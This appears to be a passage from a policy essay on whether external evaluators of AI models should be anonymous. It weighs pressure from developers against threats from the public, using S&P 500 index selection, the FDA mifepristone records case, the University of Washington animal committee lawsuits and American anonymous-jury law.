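A small clue can push an evaluator past this threshold. If a report reveals that its author is one of three virologists on a public roster, a developer guessing at random has a one-in-three chance of identifying the author.

The threshold also depends on how the evaluator expects the developer to behave. If the developer would retaliate only half the time, the expected loss is 100p and the threshold rises to 50%. An evaluator who values honesty at more than 200 will not give in even if identification is certain. Zamir and Engel think that many people care enough about their duties to resist temptation. They cite an experiment in which merely giving participants the role of disinterested supervisor led them to spend their own resources restraining misbehaviour among strangers.

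Retaliation against an evaluator's organisation works differently. The organisation's name is normally on the report, so the developer does not have to guess. If it refuses to share its next model, a project may close and the evaluator may lose work whether or not anyone knows who wrote the report. Call this unavoidable personal loss c. The evaluator now bends when

200p + c > 50.

| What the developer does | Loss if it identifies the evaluator | Loss even if it does not | Evaluator bends when p is |
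|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliates against the individual | 200 | 0 | above 25% |
| Retaliates against the individual half the time | 100 on average | 0 | above 50% |
| Retaliates against the individual and slightly harms the organisation | 200 | 30 | above 10% |
| Severely harms the organisation | 0 | 60 | any value, even zero |

Anonymity reduces p but leaves c unchanged. When c is 30, a smaller risk of exposure is enough to make the evaluator give in, and when c is 60, the evaluator gives in even with perfect secrecy. Anonymity would also offer little protection if a developer stopped hiring anyone from the organisation, because the developer would not need to identify the author. The organisation's director, who has to keep everyone employed, may feel the pressure most strongly and could soften a report that its authors were willing to publish unchanged.

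For embedded evaluators, p is 1 for any finding the developer can trace to them, even if the public never learns their names.

### The secret committee behind the S&P 500

The S&P 500 is a test of whether outsiders can get around a secret committee by dealing with its employer. The index tracks large American companies, and about $13.5 trillion followed it or used it as a benchmark in 2021, according to Axios' *S&P denies allegations it sells index inclusion* (2021). A committee of six to ten S&P Dow Jones Indices employees chooses which companies to include. Joining often raises a company's share price, so companies have good reason to try to influence the committee.

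Until 2019 the public knew the identity of only one committee member, its chair, David Blitzer. Zamir and Engel suggest that this secrecy may help explain why the index has succeeded without regulation, because it protects members from threats and rewards. They also worry less about direct conflicts of interest on this committee, because its members work full time for the company, which forbids interests that conflict with their work.

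But another part of S&P sells credit ratings, which assess how likely a company is to repay its debts. Ratings are the parent company's largest source of revenue (Li, Liu and Wei, 2022, presentation). *Is Stock Index Membership for Sale?* (Li, Liu and Wei, 2021) investigated whether buying a rating helped a company join the index.

They first measured how much discretion the committee had by testing how well S&P's published criteria, such as a company's size and how often its shares trade, predicted the committee's decisions from 1980 to 2018. The criteria accounted for about 63% of the variation in which companies belonged to the index at a given time, but only about 3% of the variation in which ones joined in a given quarter. For the Russell 1000, a comparable index, the figures were 93% and 75%. The 3% figure is not suspicious in itself, because more than 500 companies usually meet the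 S&P 500's criteria and the committee has to choose among them, but this leaves room for other influences.

They also found that companies that bought ratings from S&P were more likely to join the index, while those that bought ratings from Moody's, a competitor without a share index, were not. This comparison helps to rule out company growth as the explanation. Growing companies may be more likely both to need ratings and to deserve a place in the index, but in that case Moody's customers should also have been more likely to join.

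Two further tests suggest that companies thought buying ratings would help them join the index, though they do not show that the committee rewarded them for it. When a merger between two members opened a place, large companies outside the index bought more ratings from S&P relative to Moody's, especially in years when joining had recently brought larger gains in share price. In 2002 S&P made foreign companies ineligible, and seven lost their places. Foreign companies then bought fewer S&P ratings relative to American companies, with no similar change at Moody's.

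The main finding remains in the peer-reviewed version, *Credit Rating Purchases and S&P 500 Index Membership Decisions*. In a 2026 column for Free Malaysia Today, *Can companies buy their way into the S&P 500?*, Shang-Jin Wei puts the chance of joining the index at 15.5% for non-member companies in general and 21.4% for those that had recently bought an S&P rating. He now says the published criteria explain at most 15% of additions, which is still low but higher than the 3% in the working paper.

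The working paper found that companies the committee admitted for reasons the rules could not explain had later share returns 6.4 percentage points lower over three years than those of other entrants. The abstract of the published version omits this finding, and Wei's column makes only the weaker claim that the discretionary choices did not perform better.

S&P denies that it sells places in the index, saying that a "Chinese wall" separates the committee from the ratings business and that the two do not discuss individual companies. The study observed decisions and purchases, not the committee's deliberations, so it cannot disprove S&P's account. But a ban on conversations may not be enough, because credit ratings are often public and a committee member could learn from them which companies were customers.

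If Li and colleagues are right, companies improved their chances by paying the committee's employer, without needing to know who was on the committee. The study does not compare the secret committee with a fully public one, so secrecy may still have prevented bribes or threats to individual members.

Some AI evaluators are in a similar position. Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate it, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports. Accenture could still lose that business if the relationship soured, even if the names of its testers were hidden. Smaller evaluators could be more dependent on their clients than S&P, which has many potential customers for its ratings, because an organisation that tests only the most advanced models has only a handful of developers to work with.

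### Stakes that exist before anyone applies pressure

Zamir and Engel argue that whether anonymity is suitable depends on where a conflict of interest comes from. It can help when outsiders might harm or reward someone who has no personal stake in the decision, but it makes matters worse when the person already has a stake. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer, has accepted a job there or works for a rival will gain or lose from the finding even if nobody learns who wrote it, and anonymity prevents outsiders from discovering the conflict. Zamir and Engel conclude that people with such conflicts should not take part, and that excluding them matters even more when the decision-maker is anonymous.

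If an evaluator hopes that the developer will one day hire them, hiding their name from the developer may help, because it cannot reward an author it cannot identify. But once the developer has offered them a job, they have a direct stake, and hiding their name from the public would conceal a reason to distrust the finding.

Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would be difficult in a field this small. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading companies. They cite researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, including shared networks and similar views about AI risk. Strict rules against such ties might leave too few experts, but relaxing them would admit evaluators whose friends' livelihoods depend on the result.

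Anonymity can make such ties harder to detect, since sometimes the only check is the person's own declaration of no conflict. For example, an editor may not know that a referee has a long-standing feud with an author. Zamir and Engel reply that most academics take refereeing seriously and turn down reviews that involve a conflict. AI evaluation is a younger field with more money at stake, so evaluators may be less likely to do so. An overseer who knew the evaluators' names and interests could check their declarations, but the public would then have to trust the overseer.

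### Whether developers and the public have equal power

Zamir and Engel also expect anonymity to work best when the winners and losers from a decision are equally able to reward or punish the decision-maker, because the decision-maker then has less reason to leak their own name. Suppose an evaluator clears a model and could obtain a favour worth 100 by telling the developer who cleared it. The evaluator would gain from this if nobody else could retaliate, but not if campaign groups that learned the name could do equal harm.

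Before a release, the developer can usually put more pressure on evaluators than the public can. It is a single organisation with a lot of money at stake, and it controls access, contracts and jobs. The people whom a dangerous model might harm are scattered, and most don't know they are at risk. Zamir and Engel describe the same imbalance between regulated industries and the public. They also cite research by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, who found that people who have to answer for a decision tend to protect an identifiable group that would lose from it, even when others would gain more. Evaluators who have to answer for their decisions may therefore favour a developer whose launch might slip over the people a delay might save, who are harder to identify.

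Evaluators also face some pressure to be severe, though less than to be lenient. Campaign groups, legislators and other evaluators can criticise a lenient report. A competing developer may welcome a severe finding about its rival, and could later reward the evaluator with a job. But competitors can't be relied on to push for severity, because each will want leniency when its own model is tested. After a disaster the balance could reverse, with angry members of the public threatening whoever had approved the model.

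A developer's power to reward evaluators makes it more valuable to hide their names from the developer, but it also gives them a reason to reveal themselves, which makes anonymity easier to undermine.

Anonymity is most likely to help an outside release panel, provided that a government appoints the panel, excludes anyone with a stake and keeps the members' names from the developer. The developer could still lobby the government, but it would have no obvious way to reward a particular member or cut off their next project. Anthropic, by contrast, knows the METR staff who work there and decides whether METR will see its next model.

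## When the threat comes from the public

A stranger angry about a release can send an evaluator threats or turn up at their house, but can't cut off their access to the next model. Hiding names from the public may protect evaluators and panel members from such people, whether or not it makes their judgements more impartial.

Safety can justify withholding a name even where impartiality does not. Keeping the names of METR's staff at Anthropic out of the press may make it harder for a stranger to find their homes, though it cannot shield them from pressure by Anthropic. Panel members can also be in danger after it is too late to influence their vote, since someone who blames the panel for an accident could attack a member after the model has been approved. A discreet job offer, by contrast, can bias a finding without endangering anyone.

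The two reasons also need different evidence. An organisation that hides names for the sake of impartiality should be able to show that outsiders could use a name to apply pressure, and that the pressure might change the judgement. If the reason is safety, it need not show any effect on the judgement, but it does need evidence of danger. What matters is how much hiding the name reduces the danger:

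benefit = (q₁ − q₀) × H

Here H is the severity of the harm, q₁ is its probability if the person is named, and q₀ is its probability if they are not. When H is death or serious injury, even a small difference between q₁ and q₀ may be enough to justify anonymity. But a threat that would come whether or not the person was named is no reason to hide the name, however frightening it is.

### The officials who approved mifepristone

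In September 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug mifepristone for ending pregnancies in the first 49 days. Judicial Watch, a campaign group that sues for government records, used the Freedom of Information Act to request every document about the drug. The FDA released more than 9,000 pages, but blacked out the names of its staff and of the outside people and companies that had worked on the approval. It also withheld the street addresses of businesses involved in making the drug.

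The act lets agencies withhold personal information if releasing it would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Under Department of Justice (2014) guidance, agencies should weigh the privacy interest against the public interest in disclosure, with a very strong presumption in favour of disclosure. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 6*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., requires a "substantial probability" that disclosure will cause the harm.

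That court decided the mifepristone case, *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2006). The FDA and the companies relied on sworn statements about bombings of abortion clinics, and about websites that urged readers to find the drug's manufacturing sites and kill or kidnap the employees. Judge Sentelle accepted this as evidence of danger to everyone associated with the drug, and did not require the FDA to justify withholding each name separately. Judicial Watch had argued that the public needed the names because the drug might harm women. He replied that the names would prove nothing about its risks, and found no legitimate public interest in disclosing them. The court sent the case back to the lower court only so that the FDA could better describe documents it had withheld for other reasons. In 2020 a federal district court in Washington, D.C., recognised a similar privacy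 interest for people involved in animal research.

Sentelle did not ask whether the threats had influenced the approval, which was already complete when Judicial Watch made its request. His ruling therefore supports hiding names for safety alone. But he weighed the danger against a weak argument for disclosure. A claim that particular officials had a stake in the drug would have given the public a better reason to want their names. Outsiders could not check the finances of the FDA's advisory committee on reproductive drugs either. The lower court's earlier ruling in the same case, *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, had let the agency withhold that information, and Judicial Watch did not contest this on appeal.

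The same act applies to CAISI, which is part of the federal government, but not to METR or the developers.

### The animal research committee at the University of Washington

Another American dispute involved a group that more closely resembles a release panel. Federal law requires many laboratories that experiment on live animals to have a committee that can approve experiments, demand changes or reject them. The University of Washington's committee has 34 to 40 unpaid members and alternates. It meets in public every month and takes comments from the audience. For years it named only its chair and lead veterinarian and identified everyone else by their initials, as federal policy allowed.

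In 2021 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which opposes animal experiments, asked the university for the members' appointment letters. It wanted to check their credentials and whether the committee was legally constituted. The law requires, for example, at least one veterinarian and at least one member with no ties to the institution. The university said it would release the letters unless a court forbade it, so the members sued. A timeline in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Sullivan v. The University of Washington* (2022) and the later rulings show how often the outcome changed:

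| Date | Court | Members' main argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | District | Freedom of association | Release blocked |
| February 2023 | Appeals | Freedom of association | Block lifted |
| May 2023 | District | Personal security and privacy | Release blocked |
| December 2023 | Appeals | Personal security and privacy | Block lifted because the university may already have released the plaintiffs' names |
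| March 2024 | District | Privacy, with a new plaintiff | Release blocked |
| December 2024 | Appeals | Privacy | Block lifted |
| April 2025 | District | State public records law | Block refused |

The appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, never decided how dangerous naming the members would be. In *Jane Sullivan v. University of Washington* (Ikuta and Fitzwater, 2023), it held that freedom of association did not protect their names, because they were carrying out an official duty and had not joined together to promote shared views. Fitzwater added that the state could still pass a law to protect members who were at risk. In *Poe v. University of Washington* (2024), the court held that a person's name and membership of an official committee are not highly sensitive in the way medical or sexual history is.

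John Chun, the district judge in the later lawsuit, did weigh the evidence of danger, and reached opposite conclusions a year apart. In March 2024 he blocked the release of the committee members' names in *P Poe 5 et al v. University of Washington et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington). He noted that activists had picketed the homes of two members. The director of the university's primate research centre had received threatening texts on her personal phone, and a researcher with no connection to the university had received death threats. At public meetings, an activist had used the names of the chair's cats and asked how she would feel if someone experimented on them. Chun followed an earlier ruling that courts must discount a harm by its probability, and decided that harassment was likely enough to justify secrecy. He thought the public had little need for the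 names because the committee's meetings and reports were already open.

By April 2025 the Ninth Circuit had rejected the privacy argument, so the members had to rely on Washington's public records law, which required them to show that releasing the names would clearly be against the public interest and would substantially and irreparably damage a person or a vital government function. In *Poe v. University of Washington* (2025), Chun found that they were unlikely to show this. The university had given PETA the names of the members serving in March 2021, and those names had been public since August 2022. Almost all of those people still served on the committee, and the university had appointed about 20 members since the first release. The researchers who had suffered the worst harassment were prominent advocates of animal research and did not sit on the committee. A "menacing" message had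 led the committee to cancel its December 2024 meeting, but the sender had used a public office address and did not need any member's name, so q₁ and q₀ in the formula were the same for that message.

The evidence for naming members is weaker than it looks. The committee still promised to hide the names of people who joined after 2021, so their appointments do not show that it could have recruited as easily without that promise. Chun's discussion of harm also omitted the pickets he had cited the year before. Neither ruling says whether the two members whose homes activists picketed had already been named publicly.

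The period without serious reported harm was also short. Suppose that 35 people were publicly named from August 2022 to April 2025, which is about 93 person-years. If each had a 3% chance of being attacked each year, independently of the others, there would still be about a 6% chance that nobody was attacked. The committee's experience therefore makes a high risk unlikely but cannot rule out a lower one.

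The parties ended the lawsuit on 28 April 2025, according to their *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2025), and PETA then demanded that the committee stop using initials. PETA's *Victory! University of Washington Animal Oversight Committee to Reveal Members' Full Names* (2025) reports that the state agreed in August to use full names in appointment letters, meetings and minutes. In November PETA alleged that the names revealed a committee "stacked with industry insiders" and asked the federal government to investigate, according to its *UW Ran Corrupt Animal Experiment Oversight Committee While Receiving Millions* (2025). This is a campaigner's accusation, not a finding, but other people can use the full names to check it.

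Another University of Washington committee already named its members. The biosafety committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) list them by full name and role, including one from the primate research centre.

### Attacks on people in AI

Both courts had to decide whether violence against some people in a field is evidence of danger to others. Sentelle treated bombings of clinics as relevant to the safety of FDA officials, though he also had evidence from the websites that threatened the manufacturer's employees. Chun refused to assume that committee members would suffer what well-known researchers had suffered. Anyone who cites recent violence against AI executives as a reason to hide evaluators' names faces the same question.

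The most serious reported case began at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, when a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. State prosecutors charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearms charges, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The authorities said he opposed AI and had written about "our impending extinction". He had not yet stood trial in July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*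 (2026).

Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that police found a document on the man that called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to shoot at Altman's house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, but Thubron gives no motive, so the shooting may have had nothing to do with AI.

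These accounts describe threats to executives, investors, a guard and the people in OpenAI's offices, but do not mention evaluators or release-panel members. An attack on the best-known executive in AI does not show that a little-known tester is in similar danger.

Altman's being publicly known probably mattered in the attack on his home, because the attacker had to know who ran OpenAI and where Altman lived. The reports do not explain how the attacker found the address. But anonymity would not have protected everyone he allegedly threatened. The guard was in danger because of where he worked, and someone could have made the threat at headquarters knowing only the company's name and location. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI that morning, named in the press or not, would have faced the same danger as the staff.

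Under Chun's approach, evaluators would need evidence of threats to people in their own role, such as a list of targets that included testers. Sentelle's approach might let them rely on violence against others connected with the same product. His approach is easier to defend when the possible harm is death, because the first attack on an evaluator could be fatal. But even he had evidence of threats to several groups of people connected with the drug. If violence against an executive were enough to justify withholding the names of everyone who evaluates AI, an organisation could keep its staff anonymous indefinitely without ever showing that anyone had threatened them.

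### Criticism, threats and narrower protections

To avoid criticism, decision-makers may describe it as a threat. More controversial decisions draw more angry messages, so a lenient standard would allow the most secrecy where the public most wants to know who decided. The Reporters Committee similarly argued in the Washington case that transparency matters more for committees that advise on controversial subjects. During the 2024 appeal, one judge said that the members had a role in public policy and that "with that comes some criticism", according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit sides with PETA*.

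Some of the conduct in that case was offensive but not threatening. Activists regularly compared the university to Auschwitz at public meetings. An organisation could call such remarks harassment to justify secrecy, but the secrecy would protect its reputation more than anyone's safety.

A Washington state law on animal research defines harassment more strictly. It covers threats made to stop or change the use of animals, if the recipient has good reason to believe they will be carried out. The person must threaten injury, property damage or physical restraint, or maliciously threaten some other act intended to substantially harm the recipient's health or safety. An overseer of AI evaluators could use a similar definition, which would cover a credible threat to burn down a tester's house but not a campaign calling the tester incompetent. Judges likewise usually want specific reasons before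 they hide jurors' names.

Even a credible threat may not require anonymity. The Washington law also lets researchers seek a court order against their harassers, which restricts the harassers and leaves the researchers' names public. An evaluating organisation could publish its testers' names and relevant interests while withholding their home addresses, phone numbers and workplaces. According to a Department of Justice summary, a federal appeals court let the government withhold the workplaces of some federal employees even though their names had been removed from the records. The judges reasoned that someone who knew an employee's agency or role and the area where they worked could often figure out the street address.

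These measures would not always be enough. Anthropic has already announced that METR staff work in its offices, so it is too late to hide their workplace. A determined stranger may also find an evaluator's home address from their name, even if their employer never publishes the address. In one case that Chun cited in 2024, a news article reported that PETA had sent a researcher's new neighbours letters containing her name and home address.

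An evaluator who faces a specific threat may therefore have a good reason to stay anonymous even if their colleagues don't have one. An overseer could withhold that person's name and publish the others, much as some rules on naming auditors make exceptions for security. Sentelle let the FDA protect a whole group at once, so the agency didn't have to justify thousands of redactions one by one. A team of six evaluators is small enough for an overseer to consider each person separately, although naming five would make the sixth easier to identify.

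## Anonymous juries: the rules, the evidence and the limits of the comparison

American courts have been hiding jurors' names since the 1970s, partly for jurors' safety and partly to keep them impartial. Zamir and Engel point out that legal scholars have written little about anonymity as a way of making other decision-makers impartial, so most of the relevant law and argument concerns juries. It may not apply directly to AI evaluators and release panels, because much of the argument for hiding jurors' names depends on the fact that a juror is usually a stranger whom the court has picked largely by chance and who decides only one case.

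### How lawyers question jurors they cannot name

Before an ordinary American trial, the judge and the lawyers question potential jurors to find out whether they can be fair, a process called voir dire. A lawyer can ask the judge to remove someone for bias, and can reject a limited number of others without giving a reason (a "peremptory challenge"). The lawyers normally know the potential jurors' names.

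An anonymous jury is still questioned, but the court withholds some of the jurors' details. Mangat (2018), in *A Jury of Your [Redacted]*, shows how loosely American judges use the term. In an "innominate" jury, the court withholds only the jurors' names. In a "numbers jury", people in court refer to jurors by number, though in one such trial the lawyers and the defendant knew the names.

Long questionnaires make up for some of the missing information. *Nameless Justice* (King, 1996), a law professor's case for making juries anonymous in all criminal trials, mentions a 68-page questionnaire. To show how much lawyers can learn this way, King imagines "Juror Number 92", a 58-year-old white man from the west side of Detroit who has worked for the postal service for 35 years, generally votes Republican, believes that women should stay at home with their children, and likes fishing. She asks what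 his name and address would add.

Lawyers would learn more from jurors' names now than in 1996. Mangat describes software that lawyers use to find jurors' social media profiles, work histories and interests, and sometimes evidence of bias serious enough to disqualify them. Lawyers need a juror's name to run these searches.

King replies that jurors may be more honest if nobody can identify them. She cites interviews with 190 people who had served on juries in serious criminal trials. About a quarter had not disclosed when questioned that they or their relatives had been victims of crime. The researchers thought some had misunderstood the question or had no time to answer, and others wanted to avoid embarrassment. This shows that named jurors withhold relevant facts, but not that anonymity would make them disclose more. A California judge who had regularly used anonymous juries told reporters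 that people spoke more freely, though King concedes that he was a biased source.

Courts also limit who can match the numbers to the names. According to a manual that King quotes, only the payroll clerk needs the list. In the federal court in Manhattan that introduced anonymous juries, neither the judge nor the other jurors knew a juror's name. Some courts have federal marshals collect jurors from a secret meeting point and drive them to the courthouse.

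The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, calls a jury "anonymous" if the judge hides the jurors' names from the parties, and "confidential" if the judge hides them only from the public. Other courts treat the two as one practice. A judge who wants a confidential jury has to start from the presumption that court records are open.

Mangat recommends this approach because it matches the secrecy to the threat. In 2015 a Baltimore judge ordered an anonymous jury for a police officer charged over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man, because intense media coverage might lead to harassment of jurors. Mangat argues that nothing about such a defendant suggests he would harm jurors, so the court should have withheld their names from the public but not from the lawyers. An embedded evaluator whom the press does not name is, in the Seventh Circuit's terms, confidential rather than anonymous.

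### From a Harlem heroin trial to Donald Trump

In 1977, the first completely anonymous American jury tried Leroy "Nicky" Barnes, who ran Harlem's largest heroin network, and fourteen co-defendants. An anonymous caller had threatened to kill a prosecution witness, and another potential witness was reportedly found murdered on the eve of the trial, but nobody had threatened the jurors. The prosecution asked the judge to isolate the jury. He refused, and instead withheld the jurors' names, addresses, religions and ethnic backgrounds. He did not ask either side for its views and rejected the defence's attempts to object. The jury convicted Barnes and ten others.

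In *United States v. Barnes* (1979), an appeals court upheld the convictions. It found that defendants had no general statutory or constitutional right to jurors' details, and that questioning jurors about matters likely to come up in the trial was enough. The court thought anonymity would protect the jurors and help "to avoid all possible mental blocks against impartiality". Judge Meskill dissented, arguing that anonymity could not guarantee impartiality and made it harder for lawyers to use their peremptory challenges. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and by 2018 it had not ruled on when courts may use anonymous juries.

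Every federal appeals circuit has since seen at least one. Most apply a test with two parts: the judge must have a strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection, and must take reasonable precautions to limit any harm to the defendant's case. *United States v. Ross* (1994), an appeal involving major drug organisations, listed five factors that can supply the strong reason in some combination:

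1. The defendant's involvement in organised crime.
2. The defendant's participation in a group that could harm jurors.
3. Past attempts by the defendant to interfere with the courts.
4. The prospect of a long prison sentence and heavy financial penalties.
5. Publicity that could expose jurors' names and lead to intimidation or harassment.

Mangat thinks these factors give judges too much freedom. The first factor can require a judge to assume, before hearing the evidence, part of what the prosecution has to prove. The fourth would apply to a large share of defendants, because federal crimes routinely carry long sentences. Appeals courts sometimes intervene. In 1996 one ruled that a judge had wrongly ordered an anonymous jury for a police officer who had no links to organised crime, had not tried to interfere with the courts and had attracted little publicity.

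The trials of Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana, show how far the practice had moved from its origins. In 2000, one anonymous jury convicted him over bribes for riverboat casino licences and another acquitted him in an insurance case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Secret Justice Anonymous Juries*. Mangat says one of these trials involved no organised crime and no physical danger to jurors. The judge's reasons for anonymity were attempts to tamper with witnesses and bribe a judge, the possible penalties, and the fact that reporters had tracked down jurors in an earlier related trial despite an order protecting them.

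The editor of a Baton Rouge newspaper wanted the jurors' names so she could understand the two verdicts and keep an accurate record. "History loses", she said of the secrecy. Historians of AI might have the same complaint about an unnamed panel that approved an important model, even after there was no point in pressuring its members.

State rules vary more. Minnesota lets a judge restrict access to jurors' details only if there is strong reason to believe that outside threats endanger their safety or impartiality. The judge must hold a hearing, make detailed written findings of fact, lift the restriction when jurors no longer need it, and minimise any disadvantage to the parties. Zamir and Engel call the rule commendable. The judge in the Barnes trial did not hear the parties before deciding, which would have broken the Minnesota rule.

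When Mangat wrote, New York law let judges withhold jurors' addresses but not their names. A state appeals court applied that rule in 2017, ordering a new trial for alleged gang members because the trial judge had used an anonymous jury. One appeals judge dissented, arguing that the law was meant to protect jurors but no longer did, because anyone in the courtroom can now look up a juror's family and job on a phone.

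Anonymous juries have since decided some of the country's most closely watched cases, including Donald Trump's criminal trial over hush money and both defamation cases that the writer E. Jean Carroll brought against him (Ressler, 2024). Carroll's cases were civil, whereas King had limited her proposal to criminal trials because she found little evidence that civil jurors feared retaliation. Ressler argues for anonymity to protect jurors' privacy, and opens with the jury that tried Michael Jackson in 2005, whose members asked to "return to our private lives as anonymously as we came".

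### King's case for hiding every juror's name

King proposes that courts seal jurors' names, addresses and phone numbers in every criminal case, at least in cities, so that judges don't have to decide which defendants are dangerous. Lawyers could get a name by showing that it was likely to lead to evidence of bias or misconduct, and the public could get one after the trial if the juror or the court agreed.

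She begins with jurors' fears. The jurors who acquitted the police officers who had beaten Rodney King received threats and disturbing phone calls. In Florida, a kidnapping victim used public records to write to the jurors who had acquitted his alleged captor, saying he hoped someone close to them would die horribly. After reports of this, the proportion of people who failed to turn up for jury service doubled. She admits that jurors' fears probably exceed the real danger, but fear alone can keep people away or distract them during a trial.

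Two judges in Los Angeles County offered anonymity to everyone who came to their courts for jury service. In one court, only six or seven of 2,800 people chose to have their names made public. The wording of the question may have affected the answers. The other judge said everyone raised a hand when he asked who would prefer to be identified by number, and nobody did when he asked who would prefer to be identified by name. A higher court stopped the practice after public defenders complained.

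King's most original argument is that if judges hide jurors' names only in dangerous cases, jurors can infer that the defendant is dangerous. Suppose that one defendant in ten is a threat to jurors, and that judges hide the names in 80% of those cases and in 10% of the rest. In every hundred trials, eight dangerous defendants and nine harmless ones will face anonymous juries. An anonymous juror can therefore put the chance that the defendant is dangerous at 8 in 17, or 47%, instead of 10%. If every jury is anonymous, jurors can infer nothing about the defendant from their anonymity, and the chance stays at 10%.

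She compares this with metal detectors at airports, which would alarm passengers if staff used them only for the most dangerous flights. She took the comparison from a defence lawyer challenging an anonymous jury. He conceded that his client would have had no such complaint if every jury were anonymous.

Routine anonymity would also let judges be honest with jurors. Judges often tell anonymous jurors that the practice is not unusual and is meant to protect them from the media. One appeals judge said that a colleague who gave this explanation had told the jury "a little white lie".

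Similarly, if an overseer hid AI evaluators' names only when they tested one developer, readers might suspect that the developer had threatened the evaluators. A rule covering every developer would avoid this, but it would also hide the names of many people who did not need protection. That is a greater drawback when readers have good reasons to want the names.

King does not think the public has good reasons to want jurors' names, because jurors were never meant to answer to the public. The court system cuts them off from political pressure, keeps their discussions private and does not let voters remove them. An appeals court wrote approvingly in 1942 that after a verdict jurors "separate and melt anonymously in the community from which they came". King contrasts them with judges, legislators and prosecutors, who she thinks should be accountable. She quotes another scholar's observation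 that jurors have no robes, tenure or professional training.

This part of King's argument gives little support to anonymous release panels. A standing panel that decides which models may go on sale exercises continuing power, like an official, and its members accept the job voluntarily. King also warns that anonymity may not work in small communities, where "a glimpse of a face" or a few facts about someone's work would be enough to identify them. Very few virologists test frontier AI models, so one of them would be easier to identify from such facts than someone who has spent 35 years at the Detroit post office.

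She also acknowledges that most judges had never used an anonymous jury, and that those who had usually did so in notorious cases. She presents her claims about better deliberation and more willing jurors as hypotheses, as untested as the opposing predictions of harm.

### Unaccountable jurors and bribed ones

Courts wary of anonymous juries have mostly worried about the defendant's presumption of innocence. *The Repercussions of Anonymous Juries* (Keleher, 2010) reviewed decisions from Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, which Zamir and Engel cite for the concern that anonymity makes the defendant look dangerous. Wertheim (*Anonymous Juries*, 1986) dismissed this objection as resting on "dubious assumptions concerning juror psychology" and thought other accepted courtroom practices did more damage. King's proposal largely answers the objection if she is right that jurors stop drawing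 conclusions from a practice once it is routine.

Mangat also objects that people who lose their individual identity in a group may put in less effort and go along with the majority. An anonymous juror with doubts might be less willing to voice them. If he is right, making every jury anonymous would spread the problem to every trial. King thinks jurors still have to defend their opinions to one another and, later, to their families. Release-panel members who argue in the same room would also have this protection, but an evaluator who works alone would not.

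Anonymity may also make corruption harder to detect, and it did not prevent corruption even in the Barnes trial. Mangat, drawing on Keleher, recounts that a co-defendant named Fisher discovered that an acquaintance was on the jury. Barnes and the others paid $75,000 for not-guilty votes, but Fisher secretly told the juror to acquit only him. Mangat argues that the jury's anonymity made the tampering harder to uncover.

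King mentions a similar case, in which a juror lied to get onto an anonymous jury and took bribes from the defendant, a mob boss. A newspaper columnist blamed anonymity for the court's failure to discover their relationship. King replies that such cases can hardly be common, because lying to the court is a crime and courts in large communities choose jurors at random.

In both cases the court had hidden the juror's identity from the public and from honest participants, but not from someone who already knew the juror. King's reply works for a city of millions, but it is much weaker for AI evaluation, where many experts have worked with people at the developers. A developer's employee might recognise a former colleague's work, while a journalist who could have exposed their friendship would not know whom to investigate.

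Courts can investigate an anonymous jury without publishing the jurors' names. In a California murder case, an uncle of one of the defendants had pressed a juror to acquit. The judge would not give the defence the jurors' names, but summoned all the jurors and let the lawyers question them in open court, and an appeals court approved. This was possible because the lawyers already had evidence of misconduct. King accepts that without jurors' names, defendants must often depend on a juror who comes forward or on information from elsewhere.

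### Hazelwood and Brigham's mock juries

Real trials cannot easily show whether anonymity changes verdicts. Judges use it mainly in unusual cases, so a difference in conviction rates between anonymous and other juries might reflect the defendants and the evidence. One anonymous jury convicted Edwards and another acquitted him, but on different charges.

An experiment can avoid this problem by varying anonymity while keeping the case the same. Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham's *The Effects of Juror Anonymity on Jury Verdicts* (1998) did this with mock juries. According to Mangat, the anonymous jurors returned "approximately 15% more guilty verdicts" than the others.

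His wording doesn't make clear whether the increase is 15% or 15 percentage points. If identified jurors convicted in 40% of cases, the first would bring the rate to 46% and the second to 55%. It is also unclear whether he is counting individual votes or the verdicts of whole juries, which matters because King relies on group discussion to correct careless individual judgements. The figure is therefore better evidence that anonymity can make verdicts harsher than it is of the size of the effect.

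Hazelwood and Brigham also told some anonymous jurors that the aim of anonymity was to prevent harassment by outsiders, and others that it was to keep them safe. Neither explanation significantly affected the verdicts. Mangat concludes that judges cannot rely on such explanations to undo the effects of anonymity.

The result may also help explain why anonymous jurors were harsher. If they convicted more often because they thought the defendant was dangerous, those who heard about threats to their safety should have convicted most. There was no clear difference, which fits better with Mangat's theory that anonymous people feel less responsible. If that theory is right, making anonymity routine would not help. But jurors may have ignored the explanation they were given for their anonymity and guessed that the defendant was dangerous, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest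 difference.

Convicting more often makes a jury more accurate when the evidence proves guilt and less accurate when the evidence is weak. An experimenter would therefore need to test both kinds of case to tell whether anonymity made jurors more careless, more willing to convict the guilty, or more severe in general.

A mock trial also cannot test the main benefit of anonymity, because nobody will threaten or bribe the participants. The experiment can measure what happens when people feel less accountable, but not whether anonymity would have stopped a juror from acquitting a dangerous defendant out of fear. Its results are most relevant to real cases in which outside pressure is weak.

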